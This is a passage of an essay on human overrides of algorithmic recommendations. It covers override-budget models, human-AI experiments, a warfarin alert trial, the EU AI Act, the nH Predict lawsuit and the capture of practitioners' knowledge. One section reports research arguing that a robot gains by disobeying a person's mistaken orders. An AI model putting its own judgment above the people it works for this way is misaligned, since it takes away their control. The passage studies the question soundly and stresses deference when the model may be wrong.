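
$$V(\tau-1,k)-V(\tau-1,k-1),$$

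where $V$ is the expected total benefit, $\tau$ is the number of periods left and $k$ is the number of overrides left. This threshold is what one more override would be worth in the remaining periods.

How often a manager should override depends on how rare the big gains are. If a manager has one override to use over two weeks, and there is a 50 per cent chance that next week will bring a useful override, which gains \$200 on average, the threshold this week is \$100. If useful overrides always gain between \$150 and \$250, the manager should use the first one that comes along. But if nine in ten gain \$50 and the tenth gains \$1,550, the average is still \$200, and the manager should let most of them pass. Multiplying every gain by ten would also multiply the threshold by ten, so the manager would override just as often. Pokharel and colleagues prove this for any number of periods and overrides.

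Pokharel and colleagues compared the model with records from homelessness services in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014. Caseworkers there placed households in emergency shelter or in scarcer transitional housing. No algorithm advised them, so the researchers reconstructed the usual pattern of placements from 34 facts about each household and counted placements that differed from it as overrides. When the pattern pointed to transitional housing, caseworkers were less likely to send a household to a shelter instead if more households had recently left transitional housing. An increase of one standard deviation, about four departures in a week, was associated with 19 per cent lower odds of such an override. This fits the model, but it would also be expected simply because more places were free. Overrides were also more common on Mondays, perhaps because cases had built up over the weekend. The researchers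 treat these results as a description of behaviour and did not test whether the overrides helped.

In their model, people know exactly what an override would gain, so being allowed more overrides never hurts. The model therefore shows how to use a limited number well, but it doesn't justify a limit where overrides use up nothing scarce. The argument for a limit comes from false alarms. The practitioner described earlier made 9 justified overrides and 99 unjustified ones. If limited to 20 and able to tell strong reasons from weak ones, that person would keep most of the 9 and drop most of the 99. If all the reasons seemed equally strong, a limit would remove good and bad overrides in the same proportion.

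### Experiments on humans and AI together

Giving people an AI's advice and then the last word has a mixed record. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI alone and the two together. The person made the final decision in over 95 per cent of the combinations. The table gives differences in performance, measured in standard deviations, and a positive number means the combination did better.

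| Comparison | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| With people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 to +0.74 |
| With whichever was better alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| With the better one, where that was the person | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |
| With the better one, where that was the AI | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

AI advice usually helped people, but when the AI alone was better than the person alone, giving the person the last word made results worse on average. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves. They cite an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues that used the same design for several tasks. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. In identifying birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two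 together 90 per cent.

This supports the delegation rule's emphasis on comparing the two parties before choosing between them, but it is weaker evidence about practitioners with private information. Some participants were doctors, but others were students or online workers, and someone judging a stranger's hotel review has no private information like the grower's knowledge that a corner floods. Only three experiments divided the work between person and AI in advance. Their average effect was 0.22, but the interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, so the meta-analysis can't show whether such a division is better.

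Berger and colleagues reanalysed the same studies in September 2026 and argue that most gave people no chance to learn. Participants in a typical experiment worked through 30 cases in one session and never found out the right answers. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with feedback. Humans and AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone in those conditions (+0.12) and slightly worse in the others (−0.17), though neither figure was clearly different from zero. Where the AI also explained its advice, the averages were +0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it, and only the negative average was clearly different from zero.

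None of the experiments varied feedback at random, so the tasks with feedback may have differed in other ways. Berger and colleagues acknowledge this and call for experiments that randomize feedback. If they are right, the benefit would be larger for weather forecasters, who get prompt feedback, than for growers choosing a nitrogen rate. AI systems have also improved a lot since 2023. If AI now outperforms people in more of these tasks, and people judge its advice no better than before, giving them the last word will do harm more often.

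### Obeying imperfect instructions

An override is an instruction to the system, and people sometimes give instructions that don't serve their own aims. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, proved some results about what a robot, their word for any autonomous system, should do about this. In their model, the person knows what they want and the robot does not. The person usually gives good orders but sometimes makes mistakes, and choose order $o$ with a probability proportional to

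$$e^{Q(o;\theta)/\beta},$$

where $Q$ is the value of carrying out the order, $\theta$ stands for the person's preferences and a larger $\beta$ means more mistakes. The robot estimates $\theta$ from all the orders so far and takes the action that is best according to that estimate, even if the latest order was different.

Milli and colleagues show that if the robot's model of the person is correct, choosing the best option given everything it has observed does at least as well on average as always obeying. This is because obeying is always one of the robot's options. They also show that blind obedience is the best policy only if the person never makes mistakes. The more mistakes the person makes, the more the robot can eventually gain by disobeying, although the robot also takes longer to learn what the person wants.

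Suppose a farm manager who has only ever cancelled irrigation after rain cancels it in a dry week by pressing the wrong button. A system with a correct model would recognise the mistake, but the proof does not cover a system whose model is wrong. In simulations, a robot whose model lacked some of the features the person cared about could do worse than a blindly obedient one, and it disobeyed more often than it should have. Adding irrelevant features to the model did much less harm and made the robot more obedient.

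The flooding corner is a missing feature in this sense. A system that doesn't record flooding might treat the grower's low rate there as a mistake and correct it every year. Milli and colleagues propose a way to detect this. The robot obeys for a trial period, ten orders in their simulation, and checks after each order whether any preferences over the features it knows about would explain it. When the robot has the right features, such preferences almost always exist. If too many orders remain unexplained, the robot keeps obeying. This version did better when features were missing and equally well when none were. The model is much simpler than a farm, since each decision is independent of the next, but the check is still useful because a run of overrides that a system can't explain is a reason to defer and look for the missing fact.

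### What the formula leaves out

The delegation rule compares average losses, but a hundred slightly better decisions elsewhere don't make up for sending a child back to a dangerous home. For actions that risk such severe harm, an organisation might require approval from both the practitioner and the system. If the practitioner would wrongly approve 10 per cent of harmful actions and the system 5 per cent, and their mistakes are independent, both would approve only 0.5 per cent. Requiring both approvals would also block more actions that should have gone ahead, so it works only where waiting is safe.

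The rule also doesn't account for who is harmed by a mistake. A grower who owns the farm bears the loss from spreading too little and so has a strong claim to choose how much of that risk to take. But nitrogen that gets into a neighbour's well harms the neighbour, which is a reason to limit how much growers may add while leaving them free to spread less.

It is unfair to blame a nurse for a dose that the nurse couldn't change in the software. An organisation that enforces a recommendation should therefore take responsibility for the result. If it wants the nurse to remain responsible, it has to give the nurse the authority and enough time to reject the recommendation.

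Central control also makes mistakes happen together. Suppose each of 1,000 farms has a 1 per cent chance of a ruinous error each year. If the farms decide separately, about ten fail in a typical year, and insurers or neighbours can help them. If they all follow one recommendation with the same chance of being ruinously wrong, the average loss is the same, but all 1,000 fail at once about once a century. The delegation rule treats these situations as equal. Discretion gives some protection, because a few growers who reject a bad recommendation can warn the rest, as the call workers in Allegheny County could have done when the database fault produced wrong scores. Discretion protects much less if everyone is used to accepting the advice.

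### A trial of an alert that nearly blocked prescriptions

A sensible rule can become dangerous when time is short, as Brian Strom and colleagues found in a randomised trial published in 2010. The trial tested an alert about prescribing the blood thinner warfarin with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a combination that makes serious bleeding much more likely. Doctors ignore many ordinary alerts, so the team built what Penn Medicine, the university health system where the trial took place, calls a "nearly hard stop". The software blocked the order unless the doctor confirmed that the patient needed both drugs. Confirming was deliberately inconvenient and, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*, required a call to the pharmacy.

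The trial randomly assigned almost 2,000 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals to the new alert or to the usual procedure, in which a pharmacist intervened. Clinicians gave the intended response, not reordering the drug within ten minutes, after 57 per cent of the 194 near-blocking alerts and 14 per cent of the 148 alerts in the control group. But the hospital's ethics board stopped the trial after about six months because the alert had delayed urgent treatment for four patients, two of whom needed warfarin and two the antibiotic. Penn Medicine reports that none of them was harmed.

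At the control group's rate, about 26 of the 194 alerts would have had the intended effect instead of 111, so the block changed about 85 more orders. We can't tell whether that was worth four delays, because the trial measured prescribing, not bleeding. If 1 in 100 of those 85 orders would have caused a serious bleed, the block would have prevented slightly less than one bleed on average, and would have been worthwhile only if a delay did less than about a fifth as much harm as a bleed.

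The ethics board initially rejected the trial because it thought the block was so obviously beneficial that withholding it from the control group would be unethical, which Strom called ironic. An enforced recommendation needs a trial as much as a drug does, even when the advice behind it is sound. The advice in this case was about as sound as such advice gets, but some patients, such as certain people with HIV, still needed both drugs.

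The trial, from 2006 and 2007, is unusual. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of 69 studies, found that almost all reported better prescribing, and most of those that measured patient outcomes also reported a benefit. The review mentions one other clear case of possible harm, a rise in surgical infections after an alert meant to shorten courses of preventive antibiotics. Most of the alerts interrupted the prescriber, so interrupting doctors often seems to help. A near-block is riskier because the few patients who are exceptions may be the ones who can't wait.

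### What the law requires

European law will require that people be able to override many of the riskiest AI systems. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text of the AI Act's rule on human oversight of high-risk systems. Providers must supply these systems in a form that lets overseers understand their limits, interpret their output, stop them, and "disregard, override or reverse the output" in any particular situation. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work.

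These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, available on the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives employment, education, migration and access to essential services as examples. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. Systems already in use by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A fertiliser tool would normally fall outside the high-risk rules.

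Under Article 14, the last word could belong to a supervisor rather than the practitioner, because the article refers to the people "to whom human oversight is assigned". Allegheny County's requirement for a supervisor's approval therefore looks compatible with it. But people who have the power to override may still use it badly. The Act also requires providers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that this focus on providers neglects the design and working conditions that cause the bias, and that the duty will be hard to enforce.

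California has had a narrower rule since January 2025. Under Senate Bill 1120, a health insurer's software may not deny, delay or change care because it isn't medically necessary. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issues, may make that decision, and they must consider the patient's own history and the recommendation of the doctor who requested the care. The reviewer usually works for the insurer, so the treating doctor still doesn't get the last word. The law also can't guarantee that a reviewer who signs hundreds of refusals has thought about each one. But it requires human judgement where a mistake would deprive a patient of treatment, which is also where the patient's doctor is most likely to know something the software doesn't.

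## Designing the override procedure

The shop manager with a festival next door is free to change the umbrella forecast. How much this helps depends on what the screen shows, what happens to the manager if the umbrellas don't sell, how much time the manager has, and what the software requires before it accepts the change.

### What the practitioner sees

Suppose the screen shows only the forecast, 40 umbrellas. People often respond by making a forecast of their own and settling on a weighted average of the two, much as a farm company might blend a manager's nitrogen rate with the recommended one. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2025), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, call this naïve advice weighting when the person uses the same weights in every case, whether or not they know something the algorithm doesn't. Here is what happens to a manager who always splits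 the difference:

| Week | Algorithm | Manager's own forecast | Final forecast | Sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40 | 60 | 50 | 42 |
| Festival | 40 | 120 | 80 | 124 |

In the ordinary week, the manager should have left the forecast at 40, because the only reason to change it was the memory of last Saturday's shortage. In the festival week, the manager knew something decisive and should have ignored the forecast. The manager therefore relied on the algorithm too little in the first week and too much in the second, and no single weight on the forecast would have been right for both.

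Balakrishnan and colleagues asked people in an online experiment to predict demand for 20 products with an algorithm's help. Participants tended to average their own prediction with the algorithm's, which raised their prediction error by 20 to 61 per cent. In a second experiment, the researchers showed participants which facts the algorithm used, though not how it combined them, and error fell by 25 per cent. In a third, they steered participants away from averaging and towards using only information the algorithm lacked to decide how far to depart from its prediction, which cut error by 34 per cent.

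The manager could do the same by starting from 40, checking whether the algorithm already accounts for local events, and adding an estimate for the festival only if it doesn't. A list of inputs would also help the grower with the flooding corner, because seeing "average yield of the whole field" on it would warn the grower that the recommendation may already allow for some of the flooding. The gains may be different for practitioners in their own jobs, but the list is easy to display.

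Guo and Spiess consider replacing the recommendation with a few facts about the case, chosen by an algorithm. The person makes the decision and can check those facts and combine them with others. In a simulation using data on about 1,500 homes around Minneapolis, choosing up to ten facts to suit each home cut the loss from bad estimates by more than half, compared with showing the same facts for every home. It also did better than showing all 43 facts other than the price. Extra facts can mislead, for example when a cheap house has a feature that usually goes with expensive ones.

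People draw different conclusions from what a display leaves out. Suppose a farm tool mentions drainage only when it is bad. A manager who knows this will conclude that a field drains well if the tool doesn't mention its drainage, while one who takes the display at face value will assume average drainage. Guo and Spiess prove that a display optimised for the first manager can be arbitrarily bad for the second, so they recommend designing for people who take it at face value. Their readers were simulated, however. Also, no algorithm can highlight that a corner of a field floods if that information isn't in its data.

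A score on a screen can also look more definite than it is. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, studied this at a selective American university. They trained two models on slightly different years of past admissions. The models were about equally accurate overall, but they gave 73 per cent of the 19,545 applicants different scores on a scale of 1 to 10. For each application, admissions officers saw one model's score, chosen at random. They saw no margin of error and did not know which model the score came from, so the experiment tested the effect of hidden uncertainty but not whether displaying it would help.

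Where the models disagreed, showing the higher score raised the admission rate by 0.42 percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Lee and colleagues conclude that the officers' decisions hardly depended on which score they saw. But only about 4 per cent of these applicants were admitted, and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to +1.1 points, so the higher score might have improved an applicant's chances by as much as a quarter. In nearly half of the disagreements, the scores differed by only one point. Officers would also have produced the same result whether they weighed the scores wisely or ignored them completely.

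### Blame and reputation

A manager who orders 120 umbrellas when the software recommends 40 may have to explain the 80 left over to head office if the festival is cancelled. If the manager accepts the 40 and runs out, the blame falls on the software. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models this as an extra personal loss that people suffer when they depart from a recommendation and turn out to be wrong.

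Take a judge whose software recommends jail. Let $c_I$ be the harm of jailing someone who would have behaved well, $c_{II}$ the harm of releasing someone who doesn't, and $\Delta$ the judge's own cost of having released that person against advice. The judge will release a defendant only if the chance of misconduct is at most

$$\frac{c_I}{c_I+c_{II}+\Delta}.$$

If $c_I$ is 1 and $c_{II}$ is 4, a judge with no fear of blame releases anyone whose risk is 20 per cent or less. If $\Delta$ is 5, the limit drops to 10 per cent. A judge who puts the risk at 15 per cent after weighing everything, including the recommendation, will now jail a defendant who should go free, and the judge's private information will not have changed the decision.

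McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that the software should recommend jail less often, or make no recommendation when the case is close. This loses some information, but a recommendation in a close case contains little, and a judge who receives no recommendation can't be blamed for going against one. Their result is theoretical, but Albright found that recommending leniency made bail judges more lenient, which is consistent with the assumption behind it.

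*Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (Weitzner, 2024) describes the opposite problem, in which unskilled workers override an algorithm to appear skilled. In this model, skilled workers predict better than the algorithm and unskilled workers predict worse. Workers know which kind they are, but their employer doesn't. Skilled workers rightly follow their own judgement. If only they overrode the algorithm, an override would prove that a worker was skilled, so unskilled workers would start overriding it too.

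Suppose that half of the workers are skilled and right 90 per cent of the time, the others are right 60 per cent of the time, and the algorithm is right 75 per cent of the time. When I solve the model with these figures, unskilled workers override the algorithm about two-thirds of the time when they disagree with it, although they are right in only a third of those disagreements. Their accuracy falls to about 65 per cent, from the 75 per cent they would get by copying the algorithm.

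Fear of blame is more likely to dominate where a single bad outcome attracts attention and the person's job doesn't depend on beating the software. Elected judges, for example, followed recommendations to detain more often just before a vote. The reputation model is more plausible for a demand planner whose employer is unsure whether it still needs planners. It would explain some of the small forecast changes that planners seemed to make to show they were doing their job. Weitzner also cites a study in which patients gave lower ratings to doctors who relied on computerised advice, so a doctor could face both pressures.

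To find out whether avoiding blame or showing off influences practitioners more, an organisation could hide from supervisors, in a random sample of cases, whether the practitioner followed the recommendation. Overrides should become more common if avoiding blame was the stronger motive and less common if showing off was. In either case, it makes sense to judge practitioners on their results over many decisions, including the recommendations they were right to accept, and to judge a single override by what the practitioner knew at the time.

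### Keeping people attentive

A manager who has seen the forecast come out right for months may stop checking it. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua argues that a better algorithm can therefore lead to worse decisions. Suppose checking a case always reveals the right answer, but a worker will make the effort only if it raises the chance of being right by at least 20 percentage points. If the algorithm is right 75 per cent of the time, the worker checks every case and every decision is correct. If the algorithm improves to 85 per cent, the worker stops checking and 15 per cent of decisions are wrong.

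To test this, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to decide which of 44 applicants were good enough at maths to interview for a software job. He built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's maths, so he knew the right answers. He randomly assigned each recruiter either no AI or one of three AIs, and told those with an AI roughly how accurate it was. The table covers the last 32 applications and the 162 recruiters who passed an attention check, and its figures are adjusted for the recruiters' characteristics.

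| AI's accuracy | Time per application | Recommendations followed | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 20 seconds | – | 72% |
| 75% | 29–30 seconds | 53% | 75–76% |
| 85% | 19 seconds | 74% | 74–75% |
| Perfect | 19 seconds | 85% | 85% |

Recruiters with the weaker AI clearly spent longer on each application than those with the 85 per cent AI, but they were not clearly more accurate. The difference in correct decisions could easily be due to chance, and the weaker AI's advantage was only borderline significant on a 10-point scale that also counted recruiters' confidence.

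The recruiters with the 85 per cent AI would also have done better to copy every recommendation, which would have made them right 85 per cent of the time. Instead they rejected about 26 per cent of its recommendations, and judging from the figures, the AI was right in about 70 per cent of those cases. Checking an application did not guarantee the right answer, since recruiters working alone got only 72 per cent right. The experiment is weak evidence that a firm should buy a worse AI, although it does provide good evidence that people put in less effort when the AI is better.

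Inattention does more harm when practitioners have private information, which these recruiters mostly lacked. A nurse who stops looking at the patient because the software is usually right will miss the exceptions that the software can't detect. Dell'Acqua suggests stronger incentives or more engaging tasks. A hospital could also occasionally include a closed case with a deliberately wrong recommendation to test, without risk to patients, whether staff still notice errors.

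### Reasons, approvals, quotas and time

When the manager changes 40 to 120, the software can prompt for a reason. Choosing from a short list with an option such as "local event", and naming the event, takes a few seconds and gives head office something it can check. But if only overrides need a reason, accepting the forecast is easier than changing it, which makes the problem of blame worse. Also requiring reasons for a random sample of acceptances would reduce this bias and catch people who accept without looking. The record should also include the original recommendation, the software version and the time of the decision, and the manager should complete it before the outcome is known.

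Requiring a second person's approval helps only if that person can judge the reason for the override. A regional manager can confirm a festival with one phone call, but a call can't confirm a nurse's impression that a patient looks worse than yesterday. Approval also takes time. Suppose half of 100 proposed overrides would each gain \$10 and the other half would each lose \$10. An approver who lets through 80 per cent of the good ones and 40 per cent of the bad ones raises the net gain from zero to \$200. If each request costs \$3 in time and delay, the company loses \$100 overall. If each override would instead gain or lose \$1,000, the same approval step would be well worth its cost.

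Quotas on overrides cause trouble because good reasons to override tend to occur at the same time. A farm manager who may override the nitrogen rate on 5 of 50 fields can stay well within that limit in a dry spring. But if a storm floods 15 fields, the manager has to use the wrong rate on 10 of them. A company worried about too many overrides would do better to review a sample of them than to cap the number.

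All of these rules can fail if reviewers have too little time. If a proper check takes six minutes, one reviewer can check 80 cases in an eight-hour day. A reviewer who has to get through 400 will approve most of them unread, whatever the written procedure.

Making open overrides too difficult may also lead people to override the system covertly. Lee and colleagues cite fieldwork by Sarah Brayne and Angèle Christin in a police department and a criminal court, where algorithmic tools tended to move discretion to less visible parts of the organisation. A shop manager who can't change an order might report stock as missing so that the software orders more. Letting managers correct the forecast, as one spare-parts chain did, at least keeps the change on record.

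### nH Predict

A lawsuit over nH Predict, a tool built by the American insurer UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth, concerns a procedure that, on paper, left the decision to people. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of health insurers, reports that the tool compares a patient with a database of about six million others and predicts how many days of care they should need after leaving hospital. Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who had broken his leg and ankle in 2022, lost his coverage for rehabilitation after about 19 days, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate and other plaintiffs sued in November 2023.

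They allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict to deny care, although its policy documents promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that internal naviHealth documents set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1 per cent of the predicted days, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. If that is right, and the target applied to a coordinator's average, someone with 100 patients predicted to need 20 days each could have allowed only 20 extra days in total, so they could have overridden the prediction for any one patient but not for many.

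The widely quoted "90 per cent error rate" is also an allegation, and it doesn't measure the tool's accuracy. According to the complaint, about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed, and about 90 per cent of the appealed denials were overturned. Out of 10,000 denials, that would be 20 appeals and 18 reversals, and the other 9,980 denials would have had no such check. Patients with strong cases may have been more likely to appeal, though some very ill patients with equally strong cases probably couldn't. The newsletter also reports that federal investigators found that 97 per cent of appealed nursing-home denials processed by naviHealth were reversed, but the rate for such appeals in general was about 95 per cent.

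No court has yet decided whether the main allegations are true. In February 2025 the judge dismissed several claims because federal law overrode them, but let the claims for breach of contract and bad faith go ahead. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) required UnitedHealth to hand over documents on whether it designed nH Predict to replace doctors' decisions, and on how it evaluated, paid and disciplined care coordinators. The company did not have to produce the source code. The order also cites a Senate report which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-acute care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The timing suggests that they may have contributed to the increase, but the company could have changed other policies as well.

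*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026), issued in May, gives the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to treat the case as a class action. Under the same order, the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. In August the two sides were still arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence. *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) says that members overpaid for their insurance because they didn't get the human review they had been promised.

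The documents on discipline may matter more than the written procedure. If coordinators could override the prediction without penalty, a low override rate might only mean that they agreed with it, but if they risked their jobs by overriding it, the rate would be weak evidence of what they thought.

### Ben Green's criticism of human oversight

Ben Green's 2022 article *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* reviews 41 such policies. Green argues that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies do harm by making faulty algorithms look acceptable. An agency can adopt a bad tool because a person is nominally in charge, then blame that person when it fails. Green would instead make agencies justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review and approve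 the plan before the agency could adopt the tool.

Some experiments support him. Lee and colleagues cite one by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to step in when its recommendations were least accurate. In another, by Green and Yiling Chen, risk scores changed how much weight people gave to risk relative to other goals. This could undermine a policy even when the scores made people's predictions more accurate, so an agency that tested only accuracy would miss this effect.

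Human oversight has worked in some real workplaces. The call workers in Allegheny County had the records and experience to catch many of the wrong scores, and did so. Lee and colleagues also mention a randomised trial of an advising programme at Georgia State University, in which researchers estimated that about two-thirds of advisers' interventions plausibly drew on context the algorithm lacked. This doesn't prove that the interventions helped students, but it is hard to reconcile with the view that people rubber-stamp the software's output.

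In other cases, whether an override counts as a success depends on what the overseer is supposed to achieve. When Virginia gave judges risk scores for sentencing, they were often lenient with young defendants despite high scores, and the expected gains in public safety didn't appear. Someone who cares only about reoffending could call this a failure of oversight, but someone who thinks young people deserve shorter sentences could call it a success.

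These examples weaken Green's claim that people can't oversee algorithms, but not his demand for evidence. That demand is hard to meet in advance, because an agency can't know how its staff will use a tool they have never seen. A trial in a few offices would be a reasonable compromise. An agency that wants to remove the override should also have to run a trial, since evidence that people oversee an algorithm badly doesn't establish that the algorithm would do better without them.

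## Building practitioners' knowledge into the system and keeping it current

An organisation that records its overrides will often find people making the same correction for the same reason. If the grower cuts the nitrogen rate in the flooding corner every spring, the farm could add that corner to the system's map so the grower no longer has to make the change. Other knowledge is harder to transfer, and Hayek thought some of it could never reach a central office. Organisations have four main ways of trying to capture what practitioners know.

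| Method | What it captures | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Interviewing experts for rules | Knowledge that people can state | Skills they can't describe and exceptions they don't think of |
| Adding a belief as a constraint | A general judgement, such as "this manager's choices were not far from the best" | The reasons behind it |
| Learning from behaviour | Regular patterns in what people do | Why they do it, and what they would do in rare cases |
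| Learning from language and records | Questions, phrasing and solutions in recorded work | Anything that happened off the record |

### Interviewing experts for rules

The expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s relied on interviews. MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and colleagues built at Stanford University, advised doctors on serious infections using several hundred if-then rules drawn from specialists. Each rule had a certainty attached. If two rules with certainties $a$ and $b$ supported the same diagnosis, MYCIN combined them as

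$$a+b(1-a),$$

so 0.6 and 0.5 gave 0.8. This overstates the evidence if both rules respond to the same sign, much like a radiologist who counts one shadow twice.

MYCIN still did well in a 1979 test on ten meningitis cases. Specialists judged its treatment acceptable in 65 per cent of their ratings, compared with 42.5 to 62.5 per cent for five Stanford faculty members. But hospitals never adopted it for routine care, and building such systems was slow. An engineer had to interview the expert, write rules, run them on cases, and repeat the process whenever the expert disagreed with the result. Edward Feigenbaum, another Stanford computer scientist, called this the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck.

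The rules also needed constant maintenance. The computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation used a system called XCON to check that customers' orders contained all the right parts. In 1987 Elliot Soloway and colleagues reported that XCON had about 6,200 rules and that about half of them changed every year, which is roughly 12 changes per working day.

Interviews are still a good way to collect a few stable facts, such as which corner floods. They can also draw out decision rules if the expert has something concrete to react to, as when Australian farmers corrected a simulation of their own paddocks.

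### Adding a belief as a constraint

A company can use a manager's knowledge without finding out what it is. *The Value of Human Expertise* (Sturt, 2026) gives the example of a shop that can stock four products, priced at \$2, \$10, \$31 and \$40. The manager has tried two selections.

| Products offered | What customers bought | Revenue per customer |
|---|---|---|
| \$10, \$31 | Half bought each | \$20.50 |
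| \$2, \$31, \$40 | Half bought the \$2 product and half the \$40 one | \$21.00 |

Head office is considering offering the \$10, \$31 and \$40 products together. This adds only the \$40 product to the manager's first selection, so customers would either buy what they bought before or switch to the \$40 product. Revenue therefore can't fall below \$20.50. But that is 50 cents less than the manager's best selection, so head office can't be sure of an improvement from the sales data alone.

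Revenue would be as low as \$20.50 only if nobody switched to the \$40 product. For that to happen, the half of customers who bought the \$40 product from the second selection would all have to prefer the \$10 product, and the other half would have to prefer the \$31 one. A shop with such customers could have earned \$35.50 per customer by offering only the \$31 and \$40 products, 69 per cent more than the best selection the manager tried.

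If head office believes that the manager knows the customers too well for that, it can rule this case out. It then judges a selection $S$ by its guaranteed revenue,

$$\min_{\theta}\; R(S,\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta\in U,\;\; \max_{S'} R(S',\theta)\le\eta,$$

where $R$ is revenue per customer, $\theta$ describes customers' preferences, $U$ contains every set of preferences consistent with past sales, and $\eta$ is the most that head office believes any selection could earn. If $\eta$ is \$30, the new selection would earn at least \$22.10. If the belief is wrong, the shop loses at most 50 cents per customer. Sturt suggests showing head office the guarantee for every possible $\eta$, since few people could put an exact figure on such a belief.

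The example is invented and assumes that head office knows exactly how customers responded to both past selections. As Sturt points out, the belief could also be wrong if the manager was trying to maximise market share instead of revenue. Since head office never learns what the manager knows about the customers, it can't use that knowledge in another shop or tell when it has gone out of date.

### Learning from behaviour

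*Probability estimation and structured output prediction for learning preferences* (2022) calls writing down delivery drivers' knowledge an insurmountable task. In 2021 Amazon and MIT launched a contest to learn this knowledge from the drivers' routes instead. Experienced drivers often depart from the shortest route because, as *Inverse Optimization for Routing Problems* (2023) explains, they also consider things like parking and narrow streets. Contestants had to predict the order in which an experienced driver would visit a new set of stops.

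One approach, inverse optimisation, assumes that drivers are minimising some quantity and works out what it must be from the routes they choose. Suppose a driver takes a wide street that is 3 minutes slower than a narrow one, but takes the narrow one when it would save 5 minutes. The driver must be giving the narrow street a penalty of between 3 and 5 minutes. With thousands of routes, a program can estimate many such penalties at once. *An inverse mixed-integer optimization framework for learning interpretable models* (2026) applied this approach to 6,112 of the Amazon routes and tested it on another 3,072. The drivers tended to group stops by zone, and a model that included rules of this kind predicted their routes better than one that learned only a penalty for travelling between each pair of stops.

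*Learning from Drivers to Tackle the Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that learned from drivers which zone to visit next and used ordinary route-planning software to order the stops within each zone. Its score was comparable to those of the top three teams in the challenge.

That score measured how closely a route resembled a driver's. *A Bi-Objective Approach to Last-Mile Delivery Routing Considering Driver Preferences* (2024) criticizes the contest for ignoring the route's total cost. A program could win by reproducing a detour that drivers took out of habit. Amazon graded the training routes by quality, so contestants could learn mainly from the better ones, but even those can include such detours.

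A firm can also predict when workers will depart from an algorithm's instructions and adjust the instructions accordingly. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, studied warehouses of the Chinese company Alibaba, where software told workers which items to pack in which box. Workers departed from the instructions for 5.8 per cent of packages, sometimes because they had found a better solution and sometimes because they were unwilling or unable to fit everything in as instructed. The researchers trained a model to predict which packages workers would move to a larger box, then changed the instructions for those packages in advance.

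In a randomised trial, this reduced switching to larger boxes from 29.5 to 23.8 per cent of the targeted packages and cut their average packing time by 4.5 per cent. The method is easy to use because it doesn't require checking whether each worker was right. But as a result, the firm may use bigger boxes for items that workers could have fitted into smaller ones with a little training.

### Learning from language and records

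Customer-support agents do much of their work in writing, so their employer already has a record of it. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied an assistant that suggested replies to agents at a large software company. Its developers had trained a language model on past conversations, labelled with how quickly and successfully each ended and whether the agent was a top performer. The model could therefore learn habits that good agents might not have thought to mention, such as asking more questions before diagnosing the problem.

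The study covered 5,172 agents, 1,636 of whom got the assistant at different times. Access raised the number of problems they solved per hour by 15 per cent on average, and by 36 per cent for the least skilled fifth. Agents with the assistant and two months' experience did as well as agents without it who had more than six months' experience. The most skilled fifth solved no more problems per hour, resolved a slightly smaller share of their chats and had slightly less satisfied customers. Managers chose who got access first, which could have biased the results, but a small randomised pilot found similar gains in speed.

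The assistant shortened chats most for moderately rare problems. Agents already knew how to handle the most common problems, and the model had few examples of the rarest. When the assistant had too little relevant data, it made no suggestion, which sensibly left unfamiliar cases to people.

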